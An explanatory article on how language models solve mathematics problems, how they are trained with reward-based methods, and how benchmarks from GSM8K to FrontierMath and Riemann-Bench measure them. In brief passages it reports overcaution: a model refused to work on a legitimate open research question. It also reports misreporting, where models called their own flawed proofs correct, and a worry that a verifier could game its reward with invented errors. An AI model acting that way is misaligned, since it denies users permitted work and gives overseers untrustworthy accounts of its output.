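# Language models in mathematics, from solving exercises to creating new mathematics

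## Exercises, open problems and new mathematics

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Since the summer of 2025, these programs have been good enough at mathematics for professional mathematicians to use them to solve problems, look for examples, find old results and write proofs. Most public attention has gone to cases in which a model answered a question that people had failed to answer. But a good deal of mathematical work consists of deciding what to ask, choosing the concepts to ask it in and, once there is a proof, understanding why it works.

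### Basic terms

A definition fixes what a term means. For example, a whole number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. A proof derives a statement, step by step, from definitions and established facts. For instance, we can prove that the square of an odd number is odd by writing the number as 2k + 1. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and is therefore odd by definition. This proves the statement for all of the infinitely many odd numbers, which checking individual cases such as 3, 5 and 7 cannot do.

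A conjecture is a proposed statement that nobody has proved, though mathematicians often believe it. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. A prime is a number above 1 whose only factors are 1 and itself. The conjecture was still open on September 21, 2026. That day, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker version, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors.

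A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general claim. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 refutes the claim that it always does, because it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. In July 2026, as Smithsonian magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a mathematician used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old statement about polynomials.

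In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, which is roughly a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to each token that could follow the text so far, and the computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. An agent is a model plus a "harness", the software that controls which text the model receives and carries out the actions it requests. For example, if the model's output contains a request for a literature search, the harness runs the search and appends the results, and the model continues from there. A harness can also run many copies of a model side by side. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the mathematician Christina Pagel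 (2026) compares the larger set-ups to a research team in which some agents attempt pieces of a proof, others compare progress and drop dead ends, and a human mathematician frames the question and directs the work.

### The kinds of mathematical work

*First Proof*, a paper by eleven mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026), divides research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions, and finding and proving answers. Liu's division is finer and includes the later work of understanding a proof and communicating it. The table below draws on both and adds exercises, which are not research but were the starting point for most testing of models.

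| Kind of work | Starting point | What someone must find |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | A problem whose setter knows the answer and chose it for a particular audience | A solution, usually by methods that audience has met |
| Research question with a known answer | A question from current research whose author has an unpublished answer | The answer and a proof, with no published version to look up |
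| Open problem | A question that someone else has stated and that has no known answer | An answer, whichever way it goes, and a proof |
| New question | Existing results, examples and data | Something worth asking |
| New definition or theory | Results and questions that existing concepts handle badly | Concepts in which to state and prove later theorems |
| Explanation | A finished proof | Why it works, which idea is essential, what else it connects to |

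Exercises range from school sums to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and some are very hard. Research questions with known answers are a separate category mainly because they are used for testing. Models are good at searching the literature, so a correct answer to a published question may only show that the model found the answer there. To avoid this problem, Abouzaid and colleagues took ten questions from their own unpublished work and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while the public tried to solve them. Most of the ten were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works. The mathematicians note that identifying such lemmas as the crucial steps takes significant effort, and they had done this before any model saw the questions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a follow-up with formal grading.

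New questions often come out of work on something else. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for large values of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. One of them, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the resulting program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the group studied those cases, they found enormous higher-dimensional cubes in a structure mathematicians had known for 50 years. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The program contained the pattern, but people had to look at it and see that it was interesting, so the discovery is hard to credit wholly to either.

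Abouzaid and colleagues illustrate theory-building with the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Before he could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a kind of dynamics for how they change. It is hard to see how anyone could have set either of those as a problem.

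Explanation matters more when a proof is too long to read. Pagel points out that no human has read the 17 million lines of computer code that make up the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians can be sure that the statement is true and still want to know why.

### What the solver of an exercise already knows

Suppose you place n points on a flat sheet and count the pairs that are exactly 1 apart. Points in a row, each 1 from the next, give n − 1 pairs. An ordinary exercise is to check that a square grid with the same spacing and n = m² points has m(m − 1) horizontal pairs and as many vertical ones, or about 2n in total.

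In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a much deeper fact about the same points. A lecturer could set it to strong graduate students like this: "Prove that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1. Hint: use algebraic number theory." At the start of 2026, a researcher would have seen only the question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: how many such pairs can there be? Erdős had shown that the number of pairs in a rescaled grid grows slightly faster than n. The best upper bound, from 1984, was a constant times n^(4/3). Erdős conjectured that the true maximum was at the bottom of this range. Most experts agreed, and later work on other ways of measuring distance seemed to support them. A researcher might therefore reasonably have spent the year trying to prove the conjecture, which the students' exercise disproves.

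Even without the hint, the students know that there is an answer and which one it is. Liu notes that competition problems are guaranteed to have a solution, whereas a research statement may be undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. A more common difficulty is not knowing whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes two weeks of work with language models on a question from 2012 about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that keeps changing the weights on its training examples. The question was whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Several attempts to prove that they do failed. A counterexample was found after one model had set out the two alternatives and a human had explicitly told another model to try to disprove the claim. If the question had asked for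 a counterexample, the earlier attempts at a proof would have been unnecessary.

The students also know that the problem is within their reach, since otherwise the lecturer would not have set it. Researchers have no such assurance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had to estimate its chance of solving each of 100 research problems in geometric analysis. It solved nine of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open. This assurance also matters for deciding when to give up. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a test on both solved and unsolved research problems, allowed agents three hours per attempt, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT models ended most attempts within minutes. The agents solved more problems when the testers had them continue.

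A student told to prove something can assume that it is true and that no condition is missing, but this is a bad assumption in research. One of the 100 problems in geometric analysis turned out to lack a technical condition that the original had. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. At least one model had a strong tendency to trust the wording. *BrokenMath* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, when told to prove a false statement, tries to do so, and that when told to prove the opposite of the same statement, it tried that instead in 97.7% of cases. This is a small model from 2025, so the figure should not be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026.

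Finally, the facts needed for an exercise are usually at hand, often in the chapter just before it. The new unit-distance construction, by contrast, rests on ideas that algebraic number theorists knew well but that nobody had expected to matter for points in the plane. *OpenFrontiers* gives an extreme example of how much finding the right source can help. Erdős Problem 152 already had a public proof when the testers gave it to their agents. Without the live web, the agents failed in all 28 attempts. With it, they succeeded in 11 of 14, each time after opening a page that links to the proof. The example is extreme because the agents found the solution itself, which is more than a textbook chapter offers.

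Research questions with known answers are more like exercises in these respects than their difficulty suggests. The author has a proof, so an answer exists and at least one careful person has tested the statement by proving it. In *First Proof* the proofs were also about five pages or shorter, so no question required a very long argument. The design does remove the chance of looking the answer up.

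None of this is visible in the text of a problem. As a student, George Dantzig mistook two famous unsolved problems in statistics on a blackboard for homework and solved them, as he recalls in a passage that the University of St Andrews reproduces on its history of mathematics site. A list describes a problem as open when its compiler knows of no answer, so some of these problems may already have been solved. Liu mentions that Erdős Problem 397, on Bloom's list, turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese team selection test for the olympiad. The list of 100 problems in geometric analysis described five as open that other people had already solved.

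*Tales of Statisticians* draws the usual moral from the Dantzig story, that he might not have tried seriously if he had known the problems were unsolved. The story is weak evidence for this, because people don't collect stories about students who mistook an open problem for homework and got nowhere. But Wang saw something similar with language models. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to work on the AdaBoost question because it recognized it as open, and the other models sometimes did too.

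### From July 2025 to November 2026

In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students, which is a gold-medal score. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. On October 6 the company published a collection of results on open problems, introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Liu puts the collection at 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof affects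 much other mathematics because, as Kit Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

All four events belong to the upper half of the table because models answered questions that people had given them, first questions with known answers and then questions without. It is much less clear whether models also do the work in the lower half, and how reliably they do the work in the upper half when failures are counted as well as successes.

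## How a language model solves an exercise

In a town of 900 people, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and everyone owns a bag of sweets. If 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four? The question comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

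You can solve it by counting twice. Let x be the number of people who own all four things and w the number who own only one. Counting people gives w + 437 + 234 + x = 900. Counting possessions gives w + 2·437 + 3·234 + 4x = 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2,024. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 905 + 3x = 1,124, so x = 73.

A language model reaches 73 by writing text much like this, one token at a time. Two stages of training make such text likely, and extra computation when the model answers makes it more likely still.

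### Pretraining

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. If the text so far is "3x = 219, so x =", the way to predict the next token well is to divide 219 by 3. Worked solutions contain many small tests of this kind.

The choice of training text strongly affects how well a model solves exercises. For *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 35.5 million mathematical web pages, about 120 billion tokens, from a public archive of the web. They trained a simple classifier on 500,000 mathematical pages and 500,000 others, used it to find more mathematical pages, and added sources it had missed, repeating the process for four rounds in all. They also removed passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. A small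 model solved 2.9% of a set of grade-school word problems without this material and 23.8% with it. Training on research papers brought no notable improvement on any of their tests. Those tests consisted of exercises, so the result doesn't show whether research papers help a model do research.

Pretraining produces a base model. Given the question about the town, the model continues the text in some plausible way. It may write a solution, but it may also write another exam question, since exam papers tend to have several in a row.

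### Rewards for correct answers

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's output and changes the parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. Exercises with a numerical answer are easy to score, because the program only has to compare the final number with an answer key. Shao and colleagues introduced a widely used reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in the same paper.

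The program has the model attempt one question several times, say eight. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The program then computes the attempt's normalized advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose two of the eight attempts end in 73. The mean of the eight rewards is then 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantages. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so the program reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when fewer attempts are correct.

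If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

The reward also does not depend on how an attempt reached its answer, so training reinforces every token in a correct attempt equally, including any wrong turns. This crude signal has nonetheless worked well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train a base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek without first showing the model any human solutions in the desired style. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

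### Long working and many attempts

During that training the model's answers grew steadily longer, although nobody had rewarded length. The model began to check its work and try second approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Longer answers help because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own, so it can build on steps that it couldn't write down if it had to answer immediately. Once it has written "905 + 3x = 1,124", for example, the next step is easy, and a later check can still catch a mistake in the equation.

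OpenAI took this much further for the 2025 olympiad. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu says that her team let the model work for hours and that the extra time gave surprising gains. Her colleague Noam Brown says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that longer runs also slow down testing, since a model that works on a problem for a month takes a month to test.

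A cheaper way to use more computing is to let the model start again from scratch many times, which can happen in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

Probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, the probability that it produces at least one correct solution in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

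The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose p is 0.04 for half the problems in a set and 0 for the rest, so the model's average success rate is 2%. A hundred attempts at each problem will solve about 49% of the set, whereas applying the formula to the average would give 87%. No number of attempts will solve more than 50%. Researchers therefore directly measure the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, which they call pass@k. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1.

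### Finding the correct attempt

A correct solution among a hundred is only useful if someone can identify it, and outside training there is usually no answer key. For numerical answers, one option is to choose the most common answer, which raised the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' model from 77.9% to 86.7%. But if only two attempts in a hundred are correct, any wrong answer that appears more often will be chosen instead. This method doesn't help with proofs either, since two correct proofs of the same statement may have hardly a sentence in common.

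The alternative is a verifier that checks whether each attempt is correct. Suppose 2 proofs in 100 are correct and the verifier accepts both. If it also accepts 5% of the 98 wrong proofs, it accepts 4.9 wrong proofs on average, so only 2 in 6.9 accepted proofs, about 29%, are correct. If it instead accepts 0.1% of the wrong proofs, it accepts 0.098 on average, and about 95% of the accepted proofs are correct.

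Even the second verifier is not good enough for a much harder problem. If 2 proofs in 10,000 are correct, it will pass about ten of the 9,998 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. The more attempts a system relies on, the stricter its verifier has to be, which is one attraction of proof checkers such as Lean.

When a verifier explains its verdict, the model can use the criticism to write a better draft. Many people direct this checking and revising by hand. Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, who have used ChatGPT to solve several of Erdős's problems, feed its solutions back to it, have it look for errors and make it try again until it reports that the proof looks correct (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Google's system Aletheia has a separate module for checking. Castelvecchi adds that language models still miss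 many errors in proofs and report some that aren't there.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give the details of a large automatic loop:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the statement and 64 reviews of each proof. Each review lists problems and gives a score.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each of them with eight of its reviews, preferably ones that found something wrong.
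3. From each pair the model writes a revised proof, which makes 512 new proofs per round.
4. The system repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or stops when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

A proof that passes 64 reviews can still be wrong, because the same model writes all the proofs and all the reviews. If each review had an independent 50% chance of missing a certain flaw, the chance that all 64 missed it would be less than one in a billion billion. But if the model misses a flaw because it is weak in that subject, it may well miss it 64 times. The team therefore had mathematicians check the final proofs, and they accepted five of the six for the 2025 olympiad.

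### Rewards for proofs

An exercise that begins "Prove that" already states its conclusion, so there is no final answer to check against a key. Training a model on such exercises requires a person or a program to grade the argument.

DeepSeek's solution was to train the grader first. Shao and colleagues took 17,503 problems from a website for mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to give each proof in a sample a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then trained the grader, called a verifier, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

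A verifier could exploit this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and justifying it with an invented error. So the team trained a "meta-verifier" model to check whether the errors reported in a review were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the reviews, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The verifier's score could then serve as the reward for writing proofs. But when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The team gave the model a small incentive to admit failure by weighting the proof at 0.76 in the reward and the model's assessment of its own proof at 0.24. With a worthless proof, the model gets 0.24 if it accurately describes what is wrong and nothing if it claims that everything is fine.

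Training against an imperfect verifier rewards proofs whose flaws the verifier misses. The team tried to prevent this by retraining the verifier on the newest proofs. The last two rounds used no human grades. Instead, the system reviewed each proof many times, checked the reviews and derived a label from the results. Spot checks showed that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

OpenAI has said much less. Alex Wei, who led its olympiad effort, told Sequoia Capital that the early sign of success was progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". Brown said the system also ran agents in parallel, but the team probably couldn't go into the exact techniques. Hsu told Scientific American that the ability to grade outputs that are not single answers had contributed a lot. None of them explained how the grading worked during training. They said they had avoided Lean, which would have given them a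 nearly perfect grader, because they wanted methods that would carry over to tasks that nobody can write in a formal language.

### New ability or better odds

Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's existing outputs more likely. This raises the question of whether it can lead to a solution that the base model could not have produced even with enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions the same number of attempts, up to 1,024 per problem. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model never solves, but they found the opposite. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as training went on.

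| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did much better with one attempt per problem and slightly worse with 256. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, while a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more likely to use approaches the base model already had, but less likely to use rarer ones that some problems need. By contrast, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one improved its results at every number of attempts.

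Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected to the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by faulty working. When they counted only attempts in which another model also judged the working correct, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also gave a reason that training with an answer key should improve the working. Suppose that sound working leads to the correct answer with probability α and unsound working with a lower probability β. If a share c of the attempts is sound, the average advantage of a sound attempt is proportional to (1 − c)(α − β), which is positive, so training favours sound working on average even though it also rewards lucky attempts.

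Yue and colleagues' paper includes an example of the problem among the correct solutions it reproduces from the base model. On the question about the town, the model gets 73 after two false starts, but it adds the possessions up to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the solution would get full marks if only its final answer were checked.

I doubt luck explains the whole result, though.

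Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Wen and colleagues used a small language model as the judge, and it can also accept wrong reasoning.

Later experiments suggest that whether reinforcement learning adds new ability depends on the training problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning on problems in the same range improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only sometimes, did improve pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations.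 On this view, the earlier tests found no new ability because pretraining had already covered those kinds of problems well.

Training seems to help a language model more with longer chains of familiar steps than with new kinds of steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a different strategy from the one in training.

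*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used arithmetic in scrambled symbols to isolate how the methods a model learns before reinforcement learning affect its results afterwards. Some problems were easiest to solve forwards, from the starting value, and others backwards, from the result. Models trained on only one method before reinforcement learning levelled off at 50% to 60% on harder problems. Models trained on both learned which method suited which problem and reached at least 95%. No model developed a method that was missing from its earlier training.

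Training on a teacher's solutions can fill such gaps. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points lower. The method extends what the models can solve, but the new ideas came from the teacher.

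A model that fails to learn a skill through reinforcement learning may only need more training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes only a hammer will. When the games in pretraining rarely showed the switch to the hammer at the right moment, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the switch became even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the hammer worked at least once. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning the switch. If an idea is rare enough, the amount of training needed may be impractical. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving significantly on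 the base model can take exponentially many rewarded attempts.

The changes that training makes can be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

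These results support one of Yue and colleagues' claims, that rewards for correct answers mostly select and strengthen methods a model already has. But strengthening those methods can make a large practical difference. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.9 will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, while a model with probability 0.99 will succeed more than once in three. Training that produces this improvement makes the model useful for the proof, even though the base model could already do each step. The largest models in these experiments had about 32 billion parameters, so the results don't settle what training does in the far stronger models of 2026.

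### Where the questions come from

In all of this training, the model is given questions and rewarded for a correct result or for a proof that a verifier accepts. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so the advantage does not measure whether the question was worth asking. Pretraining text contains good questions, and a model may produce some of its own, but rewarding correct answers does not directly improve the questions it produces. Training a model to ask better questions would require a way to score them.

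In a 2025 conversation with Sequoia Capital, Brown, of OpenAI's team, agreed that coming up with interesting problems was still a challenge for models and called novel questions the next hurdle. He saw no fundamental barrier, but pointed out that even mathematicians need a lot of work to create a single olympiad problem.

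## What tests with known answers measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to different models to compare them. Writers of mathematical benchmarks usually know the answers, because grading would otherwise be as hard as research. Since 2021 these writers have moved from school word problems to questions from their own work, largely because models kept getting nearly full marks.

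### School and competition problems

GSM8K, released in 2021, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. MATH, from the same year, contains 12,500 competition problems. At first the best models solved about 7% of MATH, and frontier models now solve more than 90%, as Garre, Knutsen and colleagues note in *Riemann-Bench* (2026).

Researchers once had good reasons to distrust such scores. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote GSM8K problems for a test called GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy fell when they changed the numbers, and fell much further, by up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant sentence. These results are a poor guide to current models, which can use a program to multiply and are now tested on newly written problems far harder than GSM8K.

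OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME using Python, but the AIME requires only a final number. An essay from the same period, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, argues that the main idea in such contests is almost always obvious to someone with enough practice, so they need quite different skills from contests that require proofs.

Results from the US olympiad of March 2025 supported that view. Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts grade the models' full proofs, and the first models they tested averaged less than 5% of the marks. But by May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved one of the contest's medium-hard problems, according to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress.

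### The International Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 of the 42 points. They were the first AI systems to reach a gold-medal score, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Official IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in a statement quoted by Dawn that the graders found most of the proofs easy to follow. OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's proofs.

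The result was a smaller advance than it seemed. Epoch AI compared the problems on a difficulty scale for olympiads. The US problem that Deep Think had solved in May was rated 30, while the IMO problems the models could solve were rated 5 to 25. Five human contestants got full marks at the IMO that year.

GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that in July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks for their systems at the IMO. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO organizers did the grading and that the rules prohibited human help. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. In an informal test, the investor Deedy Das tried the problems on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot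 AI and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

An olympiad score is unusually reliable evidence because the problems are new and human graders read the whole argument. But the problems cover a narrow part of mathematics, limited to algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and the IMO excludes even calculus.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI had developed with funding from OpenAI. The problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research-level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Another program compares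 that answer with the correct one, so nobody grades the reasoning.

The first models solved less than 2% of the problems, Scientific American reported. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*) and 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most.

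Scores on Tier 4 rose even faster. In autumn 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. In September 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

Some of this rise comes from repairs to the benchmark. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of these errors were real. Epoch AI later corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. If models could get no credit for a third of the old problems, a score of 40.7% on the whole set was equivalent to about 61% on the sound ones. The errors may also explain part of an earlier limit. In October 2025 an Epoch AI analysis, listed in *AI in math*, carried the headline that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the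 time.

The only human comparison is with an early model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Eight teams at MIT, made up of about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, spent four and a half hours on 23 of the questions, with internet access. o4-mini solved more problems than the average team but fewer than the teams solved between them, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*.

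### Research-level questions with short answers

In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions, most of them at a three-day workshop in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes them as exercise-style, based on published research but going beyond what would fit in a paper. Every question has a single definite answer, and two language models compare each attempt with it.

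One of the easier questions to state is how many orderings of the numbers from 1 to 20 have exactly 30 inversions (pairs in the wrong order) and contain no four entries in the relative order 1324 or 2314. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, too many to check individually, so the solver needs a formula or an efficient way of counting. A model would get full credit whether it found such a method and proved that it works, or used a program to count the qualifying orderings for smaller sets of numbers, guessed a rule from the results and submitted the number that the rule gives for 20.

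Stump and colleagues tested the questions four times in 2026.

| Date | Attempts per question | Best model | Questions it solved | Questions no model had yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 20 | GPT-5.5 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 3 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 91 | 1 |

The rise from 44 to 91 in single attempts reflects access to tools as well as progress in reasoning, since the models had no web search or code in the first round and had both in the last. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter. Without one, and at a slightly lower effort setting, it solved only 68, because it often used up its tokens on repeated searches. Among other models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, without code, solved 41.

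The way questions were selected also lowered the first scores. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. A model that could solve a question half the time might fail it during this check, which would help the question qualify. When Surge AI, a company that tests models, later ran three of the models 20 times on every question, each model's average success rate was higher than in the first round: 52% instead of 44% for GPT-5.5, 20% instead of 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15% instead of 13% for Claude Opus 4.7. Such a rise is expected after this kind of screening, though different settings could also have contributed.

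A model that solves a question once may fail it on most other attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once in 20 attempts, but it solved 19 of those no more than three times. GPT-5.5 solved 27 questions every time, 48 some of the time and 25 never.

The question writers made mistakes too. After a review by language models, they removed three questions and revised 12 others, mostly in minor ways. They later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

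Riemann-Bench is smaller and less public. Surge AI keeps its 25 problems private. Professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with doctorates contributed the problems, which had often taken them weeks to solve. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it entered the set. Programs check the final answers. Garre and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts per problem, with code and web search. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average success rate, 6%, and GPT 5.2 had 2%. OpenAI has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 since then, so these figures don't describe current models.

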